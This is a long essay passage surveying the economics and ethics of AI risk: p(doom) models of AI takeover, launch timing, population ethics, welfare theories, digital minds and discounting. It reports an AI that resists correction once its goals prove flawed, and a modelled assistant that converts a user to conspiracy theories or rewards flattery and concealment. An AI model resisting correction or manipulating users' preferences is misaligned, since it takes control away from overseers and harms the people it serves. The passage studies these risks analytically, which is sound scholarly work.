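Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the most cautious conclusion. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that slow human decision-making would hold growth back, so they expect explosive growth only if AI takes over the most important decisions. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover. In their main example of a takeover that goes well, growth is 30% a year.

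A takeover can go wrong in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, or it may begin with good goals and later resist correction when they turn out to be flawed. If p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected, then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four to 0.5 gives about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer this and other combinations as illustrations. They ask how much of the risk a planner acting for humanity should accept, rather than forecasting it.

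The planner adds up the utility of human consumption over all future time, discounted at a yearly rate ρ, and counts extinction as zero from then on. Call this total W₀ without a takeover and W₁ with a takeover that goes well. An immediate extinction risk p is just tolerable when (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, so the limit is

p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, it comes to 0.28%. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and a recalculation both give 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the risk of extinction rose steadily with consumption, the planner would never accept the takeover.

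The 0.28% and the 196 years express the same result. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the total, so this planner considers certain extinction in 196 years no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today.

A lower discount rate has opposite effects on the two limits. With θ equal to 1, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable immediate risk from 45% to 88%, because a patient planner gives more weight to later growth. But it also delays the earliest acceptable date for an extinction that is sure to happen, from 42 to 267 years after the takeover.

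### Where consumption has no value

Curvature only partly explains why the 0.28% is so low. The result also depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than being dead. Growiec and Prettner set that level at 1 and suggest thinking of it as subsistence. Their published results fit a present consumption level of about 47,000, as one might get by measuring yearly consumption in a rich country in dollars and setting subsistence at one dollar a year.

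If θ is 1.5, a person who consumes 47,000 times the subsistence level has 99.5% of the utility that any amount of consumption could provide. Further growth would add almost nothing, so almost no risk is worth taking for it. The same assumption makes a year of life today worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with five in the simplified example above.

Fixing the value of a year of life at five years of consumption, and keeping their growth rates and 3% discount rate, gives much higher limits:

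| Curvature θ | Tolerable risk as published | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth five years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 9% |

More curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the claim that only an almost perfectly safe AI would be acceptable depends on where the zero point is set. The value of five is also an assumption, and a higher value would lower the limits again. Growiec and Prettner test many values of θ, the discount rate and the growth rate, but those tests can't show how sensitive the results are to the zero point.

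When θ is below 1, the calculation can give infinite values. At θ = 0.7, with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a good takeover has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. At a discount rate of 0.2%, both options have infinite value, so the formula can't rank them.

### Paying for safety

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make the takeover safe. With θ equal to 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At that growth rate, consumption would return to today's level within about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. Even for two much smaller risks, a 1% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance that the AI later resists correction, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption.

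They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That is plausible, since spending is close to zero as a share of global consumption. But the calculation gives the value of removing the risk entirely, and how much to spend also depends on how much risk each additional dollar removes, which they don't estimate.

Their measure also counts a takeover by a benevolent AI as pure gain, because consumption rises, nobody dies, and human control is given no weight for its own sake.

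### Why the verdicts differ

| Calculation | Unit | Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Quality-adjusted life-years | People alive now | 0 in the basic model, 1.5% to 5% in others | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below 97%; the best delay is usually modest |
| Jones, stripped-down version | Utility of consumption | Humanity as a whole | 0 | Run AI for about 38 years if θ is 1, about five if θ is 2 |
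| Growiec and Prettner | Utility of consumption | Present and future people | 0.2% to 5%, with 3% in the main example | Accept a takeover only if the immediate risk is below 0.28% |

Much of the gap between 97% and 0.28% comes from different expectations about what AI will provide. Bostrom expects it to make lives 35 times as long and gives the extra years full or nearly full value. Growiec and Prettner expect it to multiply consumption, and in their main example they give the extra consumption almost no value. Someone could accept both sets of assumptions about value and conclude that AI is worth a large risk if it cures ageing, but hardly any risk if it only makes people rich.

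The other large difference is whose deaths count against waiting. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of the people alive now die during each year of delay. Those deaths matter far less to someone who cares whether humanity survives but not which people make it up, because new people are born. The main reason not to delay is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom notes that Binder's 2021 model weighs this background risk against the risk of launching.

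Suppose that the background risk is 0.1% a year, and that the future after a successful launch is so large that the years spent waiting hardly count. The technology is the same as before, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best delay then grows from about nine years to about 64, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 2%.

### From launch dates to regimes

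All three calculations rank dates or yes-or-no decisions, and a governance regime is neither. Bostrom says that nobody can directly set the launch date. A pause might push AI work underground or into military programmes, or require an enforcement system that becomes totalitarian. Computing hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI could advance suddenly when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent.

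A model by Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2025) comes closer to including policy, because society chooses how much output to hold back from consumption to reduce existential risk. According to Growiec and Prettner, humanity in this model avoids extinction in the long run only if the share held back approaches 100% quickly enough. The model does not specify which institutions could make people hold back that much.

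In Bostrom's calculations, the value of a halt depends heavily on the institutions that govern it. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, launching now gives people alive today an average of 700 more years of life, and a perfectly timed halt gives them 774. A permanent halt gives them 40. A halt that would otherwise end on exactly the right date is therefore better than launching now only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 10%.

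## What if each regime brings different people into existence?

Bostrom's life-year calculation covers only people alive now, so it can compare how the same person would fare under an early launch and a late one. This method fails for later generations because the choice of regime also affects who will be born.

### Better for whom?

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries. One gives people a slightly higher standard of living during that time but later causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

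Policies that affect daily life change who is born, because they lead people to marry different partners and conceive children at different times. A child your parents conceived a month earlier or later would have grown from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. Parfit's example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which closed television down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, he argues, nobody alive would have been born under both of two such policies. The victims of the risky policy would therefore never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for them, even though it seems obviously worse.

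This is the *non-identity problem*. An AI regime that changes jobs, incomes and routines would affect conceptions at least as much as an energy policy does. The obvious way to compare two regimes is to subtract each person's welfare w under one from their welfare under the other and add up the results:

Σ (wᵢ(fast) − wᵢ(slow)).

Each term requires a person who exists under both regimes. For someone who exists only under the fast regime, the second number is missing. One could leave such people out or enter 0 for never existing, but these are substantive moral choices that produce very different measures.

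Parfit imagined two medical programmes to test whether it matters who the people are. One tests pregnant women and treats a condition that would otherwise disable the child. The other tests women who plan to conceive, and advises those with a temporary condition to wait two months. Each programme results in 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 disabled ones. If the government cancels pregnancy testing, 1,000 people a year can complain that they would otherwise have been healthy. If it cancels the other programme, nobody can make that complaint, because the healthy children would have been different people. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, though he knew people who disagreed.

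He concluded that when two choices lead to equally large populations, the choice that leaves its population worse off has the worse outcome, even if the two populations consist of different people. This principle is enough to criticise the risky policy when the numbers are equal, but it doesn't apply when one regime leads to ten times as many people as another.

### One example, four measures

Suppose eight billion people are alive now, and their average lifetime welfare will be 70 under slow and 75 under fast. Slow leads to 10 billion later people with lifetime welfare of 80, and fast leads to 100 billion with lifetime welfare of 30. No later person exists under both regimes. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so even the lives at 30 are worth living.

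In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the main ways of ranking populations. In the table, n is the number of people in billions and w is their average lifetime welfare, while n₀ and w₀ are the same quantities for people alive now.

| View | Value of a future | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | nw | 1,360 | 3,600 |
| Average | w | 75.6 | 33.3 |
| Critical level of 30 | n(w − 30) | 820 | 360 |
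| Existing people only | n₀w₀ | 560 | 600 |

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, which amounts to summing each person's gain or loss, with never existing counted as 0. By this measure, the fast regime is better by 2,240 billion units. If we leave out everyone who exists under only one regime, it is better by only 40 billion units.

On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed level. The fast regime is better if that level is below about 24.9, and the slow regime is better if it is higher. We can't determine where to set the level from facts about the two regimes.

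### What is wrong with each of them

The total view implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the example, fast would still have the higher total if its later people had a welfare of 1 instead of 30, as long as there were more than 760 billion of them.

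The average view avoids this but has an implication at least as hard to accept. Suppose the eight billion existing people are at 75. Adding 100 billion people at 30 lowers the average to 33.3, while adding eight billion at −5, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to 35. On the average view, it would therefore be better to add the miserable people than the people with good lives, which philosophers call the *sadistic conclusion*.

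The average also depends on whether one includes the dead. Greaves includes everyone who ever lives in a population. If 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 10, the average over all of history is 20.0 under slow and 22.1 under fast, and the ranking reverses. More generally, adding n people with average welfare w to N past people with average welfare b changes the average by n(w − b)/(N + n). When N is huge, this is roughly n(w − b)/N, so the average view ranks futures almost exactly as a critical-level view with critical level b would. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many other views that don't simply add up a value for each person similarly converge on views that do.

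Critical-level views also imply the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 30, adding 10 billion people at 20 counts as a loss of 100 billion units, while adding one billion people at −50 counts as a loss of only 80 billion. Lowering the level makes such cases less troubling, but a large enough population just above the level can outweigh any number of excellent lives, and if the level is low, the people in that population may have lives barely worth living.

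Compromises between total and average, known as *variable-value* views, share some of these problems. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) examines the version that MacAskill traced to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which the effect of population size levels off. Under this version, if one person exists at 100, adding one person at −1 is better than adding two people at 1, because the resulting values are about 94 and 92, respectively.

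### Views that require someone to be affected

Many people feel that good lives matter only once there is someone to live them. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Neutrality can't mean that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If it did, adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 would result in equally good worlds. But the world in which that person lives at level 100 is clearly better. Greaves credits this argument to the philosopher John Broome.

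A *narrow* person-affecting view says that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that never existing isn't worse for anyone. Parfit explains in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that, on such a view, the existence of more people with lives worth living can't in itself be better. Combined with the non-identity problem, this view removes later people from the comparison, since none of them exists under both regimes. The verdict is then the one in the last row of the table.

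That verdict would be the same if the 100 billion later people under fast lived at −30. Greaves thinks this sort of implication is clearly unacceptable. One repair is to count miserable lives against a future without counting happy ones in its favour. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes the corresponding belief about duties, the *procreation asymmetry*, which holds that we are required not to create miserable people but not required to create happy ones. With this repair, the miserable version of fast scores 600 − 3,000 = −2,400. But in the original example, the difference between later lives at 30 and at 80 still doesn't count.

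On a *wide* person-affecting view, bringing someone into existence can benefit them even though never existing would not have been worse for them. One then compares how much fast benefits the people who live under it with how much slow benefits the people who live under it. Adding up the benefits leads back to the total view. *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle* (2019) examines a version that Parfit adopted late in life, on which an outcome is better in one way if people together receive more benefit, and in another way if each of them receives more. Fast gives more benefit in total and slow gives more per person, so ranking the regimes under this principle requires some way of weighing the two.

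Other views in this family try to minimise harm, defined as the gap between a person's actual welfare and the most they could have had under any available option. If only slow and fast are available, slow harms existing people by 5 each, a total of 40 billion units, and fast harms nobody. Suppose a third regime is added that is exactly like fast except that the same 100 billion later people live at 31. Fast then harms each of them by 1, a total of 100 billion units, and becomes worse than slow although nothing in either future has changed. If this view is right, a regime's value depends on which other regimes are available, so it has no value of its own to place on a common scale.

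### Three steps to the repugnant conclusion

A cleverer formula might seem to be what is missing, but there is proof that certain combinations of attractive conditions can't all be met. Gustaf Arrhenius has developed six theorems of this kind, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of them. The second is the easiest to follow. Apart from transitivity, it has three conditions:

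- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: raising the welfare of everyone in an equal population, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, gives a population at least as good as the original.
- *Inequality Aversion*: take a well-off group of any size, a worse-off group, and any welfare level between theirs. If the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to live at the middle level.

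Start with the 10 billion people at 80 whom slow would produce, and leave existing people aside.

| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 10 billion at 80 | |
| 10 billion at 81 and 790 billion at 1 | At least as good, by Dominance Addition |
| 800 billion at 2 | At least as good, by Inequality Aversion |
| 800 billion at 3 | Better, by Egalitarian Dominance |

By transitivity, 800 billion people with lives barely worth living are better than 10 billion with excellent ones. With 790 billion added people, total welfare stays the same when everyone moves to a welfare level of 2. Someone who thinks equality is worth less than that can choose a larger number, and the argument still works. It also works for any starting population, however large and happy, so the repugnant conclusion follows in full.

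Avoiding that conclusion therefore requires giving up at least one condition. On the average and critical-level views, adding enough people at 1 makes things worse, so those views violate Dominance Addition. Greaves describes a formula by the philosopher Theodore Sider that gives the most weight to the best-off people, which violates Inequality Aversion. Counting only existing people violates Egalitarian Dominance whenever both populations are in the future.

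Better information about welfare would not remove the conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) points out that his sixth theorem would hold even if we could compare everyone's welfare on a ratio scale. That theorem also replaces Dominance Addition, the condition people most often doubt, with the much weaker condition that, for some number of terrible lives, adding any number of lives worth living instead would be at least as good. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and fixed it by proving a slightly weaker result, which he thinks is not much easier to accept.

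### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Every existing theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. As Greaves notes, accepting that conclusion and its relatives would therefore avoid all of these theorems. Some philosophers defend accepting them by arguing that our intuitions about enormous populations are biased, since few people can picture the difference between 10 billion lives and 800 billion.

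*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, Broome, Ng and MacAskill. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Some of them accept the conclusion itself, others are unsure about it, and others doubt that it makes sense.

The statement hasn't ended the dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still find the conclusion repugnant. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, argue that the conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for the total view. That could support either side. If every serious theory has this problem, it is a poor reason to reject any particular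 one.

Someone who accepts the total view must accept more than the repugnant conclusion. Adding a billion people with lives of terrible suffering, at −100 each, to fast would reduce its total only from 3,600 to 3,500. One could accept the repugnant conclusion and still refuse this trade by giving suffering extra weight. Rejecting the repugnant conclusion doesn't commit anyone to slow, because a life at 30 may be much better than one barely worth living.

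### Giving up a condition or a complete ranking

Giving up transitivity would block the three-step argument, since each comparison could hold without the last population being better than the first. But Arrhenius argues that the theorems can be restated as claims about what we ought to choose. We would then face situations in which every available option is wrong, rather than a cycle of better and worse.

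Another escape is to deny that small steps in welfare connect the best lives to the barely good ones. On a *lexical* view, some higher lives are so much better that no number of lower lives can outweigh them. Inequality Aversion then loses its appeal, because moving a few people below the dividing line could matter more than any gain to those already below it. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, argues that the conflict returns once choices involve risk. Even if welfare has large gaps, the probability of ending up below one can change by tiny amounts, and choosing a regime always means choosing probabilities. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Dean Spears objected to requiring a "satisfactory" theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and Thornley agreed with him.

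A third response is to accept that some populations can't be ranked. A *critical-range* view replaces the single critical level with a range. On this view, one population is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. Fast is better than slow if the range is 0 to 20, slow is better if it is 30 to 40, and the two are incomparable if it is 0 to 40.

This weakens the theorem but doesn't remove it. Arrhenius never assumed that every pair of populations can be ranked. If Dominance Addition requires only that the enlarged population is *not worse*, the three steps no longer prove that 800 billion people at 3 are better than 10 billion at 80. They still prove that the 10 billion are not at least as good as the 800 billion. So a defender of incomplete rankings who keeps the other conditions can deny the repugnant conclusion but can't say, as most people want to, that the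 smaller population with excellent lives is better.

How much this matters for policy depends on the regimes. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, suggest that all the main views might support the same climate policy, in which case governments could act without deciding which view is right. The same could be true of AI. If the 100 billion later people under fast lived at 85 instead of 30, fast would be better on all four views in the table. Its total would be 9,100, its average 84.3 and its critical-level score 5,860, and existing people would still be better off. The four views disagree in the original example because fast has ten times as many later people, with much worse lives.

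## Whose standard of welfare applies when a regime shapes minds and preferences?

Every view in the last section starts from a number for each person's welfare, such as the 80 for a later life under slow and the 30 for one under fast. What those numbers measure depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only how pleasant or painful a person's experiences are matters. On preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty improve a life even if the person doesn't care about them.

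Governments can mostly ignore this dispute today because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia*, money, education and health help people on all three theories, and getting the things on the objective list usually makes people happier too. But a civilisation that could design minds might produce some of these goods without the others. It could fill the future with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future might lack almost everything of value. If only experience matters, a future of friendship, striving and understanding could be an enormous waste of resources that might have supported happiness machines.

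Suppose that the 100 billion later people under fast are happiness machines. An objective list theorist might keep their score at 30. A hedonist would put it far above 80, and on that score fast would win on the average view as well as the total view. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *Theories of well-being*, suggest that the correct theory of welfare may determine whether our descendants live in a utopia or a dystopia.

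### When each future suits the people it produces

Preference theories have a further problem, because a regime can change what people want. Suppose that the slow regime leaves people's preferences roughly as they are, while under the fast regime AI assistants make most decisions and people come to like this. Suppose also that the same people live under both regimes, which sets aside the non-identity problem. The scores are assumed.

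| Future | Judged by present preferences | Judged by the preferences fast creates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 40 |
| Fast | 50 | 90 |

Each of the two futures is better by the preferences of the people who would live in it. Asking them afterwards would not show which future is better, since both groups would be glad to have the regime they got.

Judging by present preferences favours the slow regime, but it holds later people to whatever their predecessors happened to want, including wants they would have outgrown. Judging each future by the preferences people would have in it favours the fast regime, by 90 to 70. But a regime could score well on this standard by making people easy to please.

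Later approval of a choice can be weak evidence that the choice was good, as a case from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer that child to the healthy one she might have had. Few people would think that this later preference is a good reason not to wait.

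Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise based on a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation. By her present values, police work scores 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will score 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Let k be the weight on her present values and 1 − k the weight on her later ones. Police work then scores 3k + 10(1 − k) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if k is below 5/7.

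The same rule gives slow a score of 70 and fast a score of 50k + 90(1 − k), so fast scores higher if present preferences get less than half of the weight. The rule doesn't use the 40 in the table, because nobody under slow ever has the preferences that fast would create.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely a person's selves are connected, for example by memories, shared values or sacrifices one made for another. A later self whose values have changed greatly therefore gets less weight. But this approach offers little help with people born centuries from now, who share no memories with anyone alive today.

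The average can also depend on how finely one describes the possibilities. In Pettigrew's example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child, not adopting scores 1. Adopting scores 2 if the description leaves out whether the child will be an introvert, but 0 if it includes this and how the parent's beliefs and values would change in response to the evidence. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. For a choice between regimes, this would require knowing in advance what redesigned minds might care about.

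### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

AI researchers face a small version of this problem when they decide what an assistant should aim for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a system that can change how a person evaluates its actions. In one example, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates each exposure at −100, but after he becomes a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because by then the total is positive.

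"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight standards and finds a weakness in each. If a system relies on a person's initial preferences and that person is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. Relying on initial preferences can also move people away from them. A man who longs to be a poet may find that he hates the life after his assistant pushes him into it. Relying on final preferences gives the system even more reason to manipulate people than relying on ratings they give along the way. People usually judge a chatbot's answers after reading them, so training on those judgments can reward flattery or hiding information.

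Another standard uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, but this excludes any improvement the system makes to their preferences. The most cautious standard allows an action only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In many cases, only doing nothing passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this makes the standard close to trivial.

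The cautious standard favours whichever regime is already in place. If the slow regime is the default, the fast one fails because it scores only 50 by present preferences, against 70 for the slow one. If the fast regime is the default, the slow one fails by the preferences that the fast regime creates.

The mathematics can't show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. In a real case that is the reverse of Bob's, Costello and others found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would call that an improvement, but they would be relying on a view about truth as well as on what the participants wanted.

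Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence preferences and propose limits on how. One limit requires that people, judging by their final preferences, would not strongly regret what happened. A successful manipulator could satisfy this limit by shaping those final preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including protection against manipulation and against conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation and how much conflict is too much.

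Avoiding influence altogether may not be possible, because an assistant that faithfully reflects someone's values can also slow down changes in them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people whose assistants learned their past values and drew them back towards those values. Meanwhile, the values best suited to social conditions kept changing. In a simplified version with one person and steady change, an assistant multiplies the gap between the person's values and the best-suited ones by

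1 + α/λ,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person. Both are 0.1 in the default settings, so the gap doubles. In another simulation, people with a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly from an extreme shock to social conditions, while people with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

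The simulation counts this as a loss because it assumes that some values suit the conditions best, whatever people want. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making prescriptive ethical claims, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity. If we judged the trapped users by their own preferences, we might conclude they were doing well.

### Informed preferences and objective lists

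People who distrust actual preferences often appeal to the ones we would have if we were fully informed and had thought carefully. MacAskill similarly suggests that readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts can think of the correct moral view as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Such reflection would correct wants based on false beliefs, but people who start from different preferences might reflect carefully and still end up with different ones. Someone who grew up under fast might know exactly what self-government is like and still not want it. If so, we would have to say whose reflection counts.

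Deprivation can shape preferences too. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. He argued that people with little hope of improvement learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Philosophers call preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

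Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this approach into a list of ten central capabilities, including health, practical reason and control over one's environment. By her standard, comfortable people with no say in how they are governed lack a central capability, even if they never miss it.

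A list like this therefore gives grounds for criticising a regime that makes people content with too little, but applying it can also mean overruling people who have thought hard about their lives and disagree with it. Sen declined to fix a single list and left the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum's list describes a life worthy of human dignity, so it is unclear how much of it would apply to a mind without a body. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning digital beings with moral status would be wrong even if the beings enjoyed their lives and wanted to do their work. This would be hard to explain with a preference theory, particularly if the beings' designers had given them those wants.

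### Comparing one person with another

Even if everyone agreed on what welfare is, combining two people's scores would require a common unit. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. His weighted average requires a common unit even within one life. If the 90 in the table were only 65 on the scale used for present preferences, fast would lose at every weight.

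The method of gambles in the second section doesn't supply that unit. It can show that Ann and Ben each value a cure for their illness at half the distance between their own worst and best outcomes, but not whether Ann's distance is as large as Ben's. We could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but that would assume nobody has more to gain or lose than anyone else.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested asking instead whether you would rather live Ann's life, with her circumstances and tastes, or Ben's life with his. Preferences about such choices are called *extended preferences*. Your choices among gambles over whole lives would then put Ann's and Ben's welfare on one scale. Harsanyi thought that people who fully understood what causes differences in taste would agree on these choices. If they don't agree, each person has a different scale for comparing Ann and Ben. A person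 who prizes self-government might dread a contented life under the fast regime, while someone living that life might dread life under the slow one.

Sen's alternative, *partial comparability*, was to accept a range of possible comparisons. His example was Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We can say that this reduced total welfare without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering. Suppose the fast regime benefits one group by 10 units and harms another by 4, each measured on its own scale. If one of the second group's units is worth between half and twice one of the first group's, the loss equals 2 to 8 of the first group's units, so the fast regime increases total welfare across the whole range. If that unit could be worth as much as three of the first group's, the loss could reach 12, and we could no longer rank the regimes by total welfare.

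### Animals and digital minds

For humans, shared biology gives some reason to keep the range narrow, but other species are harder. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to estimate *welfare ranges*, the distance between the best and worst states an animal can experience. They assumed hedonism, reviewed the evidence on about 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, and combined several models of how those traits affect the range. They also allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Their 2023 median estimate for a chicken was about a third of the human range, but the 90% interval ran from almost zero to nearly 0.9 of the human range. This interval is so wide that the ranking of two regimes that treat animals very differently could easily depend on which estimate one used.

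Digital minds would be harder still, because we share no evolutionary history with them. We might not even agree on how many there are. Suppose 1,000 identical copies of a digital mind run for a year at ten times human speed. That is 10,000 years of experience if every copy counts, ten if identical copies count once, and 1,000 if every copy counts but we measure time by the clock. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future of varied and fulfilling lives with one in which the same number of people live copies of a single excellent life. Most people would prefer the varied future, but the other could contain more total welfare.

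Welfare comparisons also depend on where one life ends and another begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine digital beings that people run for a single task and then shut down. If 80 of these beings each have a lifetime welfare of 1, their total equals that of one long life at 80. But if a critical level of 30 is subtracted from each life's welfare, the long life adds 50 and the short lives subtract 2,320. If the 80 runs were instead episodes in one being's life, together they would also add 50.

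In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds could be *super-beneficiaries*, beings that gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans can. They might be cheap to run, think quickly, copy themselves easily, or experience pleasures much more intense than ours. A planner who maximised total welfare might then give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that both groups could do well if digital minds received 99.99% of resources and humans received 0.01%. This split would reduce total welfare very little, and humans could still be rich if the economy had grown enormously. Their compromise works without an exact exchange rate between human and digital welfare, but it requires enough growth and a guarantee that humans will keep their share.

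### What researchers can measure in AI systems

No test has established whether any current AI system has welfare, but researchers can measure some things that might bear on it. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what language models said they preferred with the topics they chose in a virtual environment, including when some choices carried penalties or rewards. Stated and revealed preferences often matched, but the models' answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare shifted with small changes to the prompt. On a preference theory, consistent choices might be evidence of welfare. A hedonist would also need to know whether the model feels anything when it gets what it chooses.

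In another 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but detecting a concept is very different from feeling pain.

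Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model (2026) combines evidence under several rival theories of consciousness. Its initial results counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively. Even if we knew that a model was conscious, we would still not know how good or bad its experiences were, or how to compare them with ours. Self-reports are particularly hard to use as evidence of a model's welfare, because a developer can train the model to say that it is content or that it has no feelings.

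## How much should distant welfare count?

Even if we agreed on what welfare is and knew how everyone would fare under each regime, we would still have to decide whether a unit of welfare in the year 3000 counts as much as a unit next year. Economists usually *discount* later benefits, which means giving them less weight the further away they are. The reductions compound, so the effects of small differences in the yearly rate become large over time. After 200 years, a benefit keeps 14% of its weight at a rate of 1% a year but only 0.3% at 3%.

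### Goods and welfare

Most discount rates in economics apply to goods, not to welfare. They usually come from a formula that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Suppose that people today give up a small amount of consumption, k, so that people t years from now can consume one extra unit. If c₀ is consumption today and u′(c) is the extra welfare from consuming a little more, the sacrifice costs k × u′(c₀). The later gain is u′(cₜ), multiplied by e^(−δt) if we discount welfare itself at a yearly rate δ. Cost and gain are equal when

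k = e^(−δt) × u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀).

Let consumption grow at a yearly rate g, and let η be the curvature of utility, which the growth models above called θ. The value of an extra unit then falls by a rate of ηg a year as people get richer, so k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t). The discount rate on goods is therefore

r = δ + ηg.

Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, gives welfare less weight because it comes later. The other term is there because an extra loaf of bread does less for a rich person than for a poor one. It gives no reason to discount a headache in 2200, which hurts just as much however rich the sufferer is.

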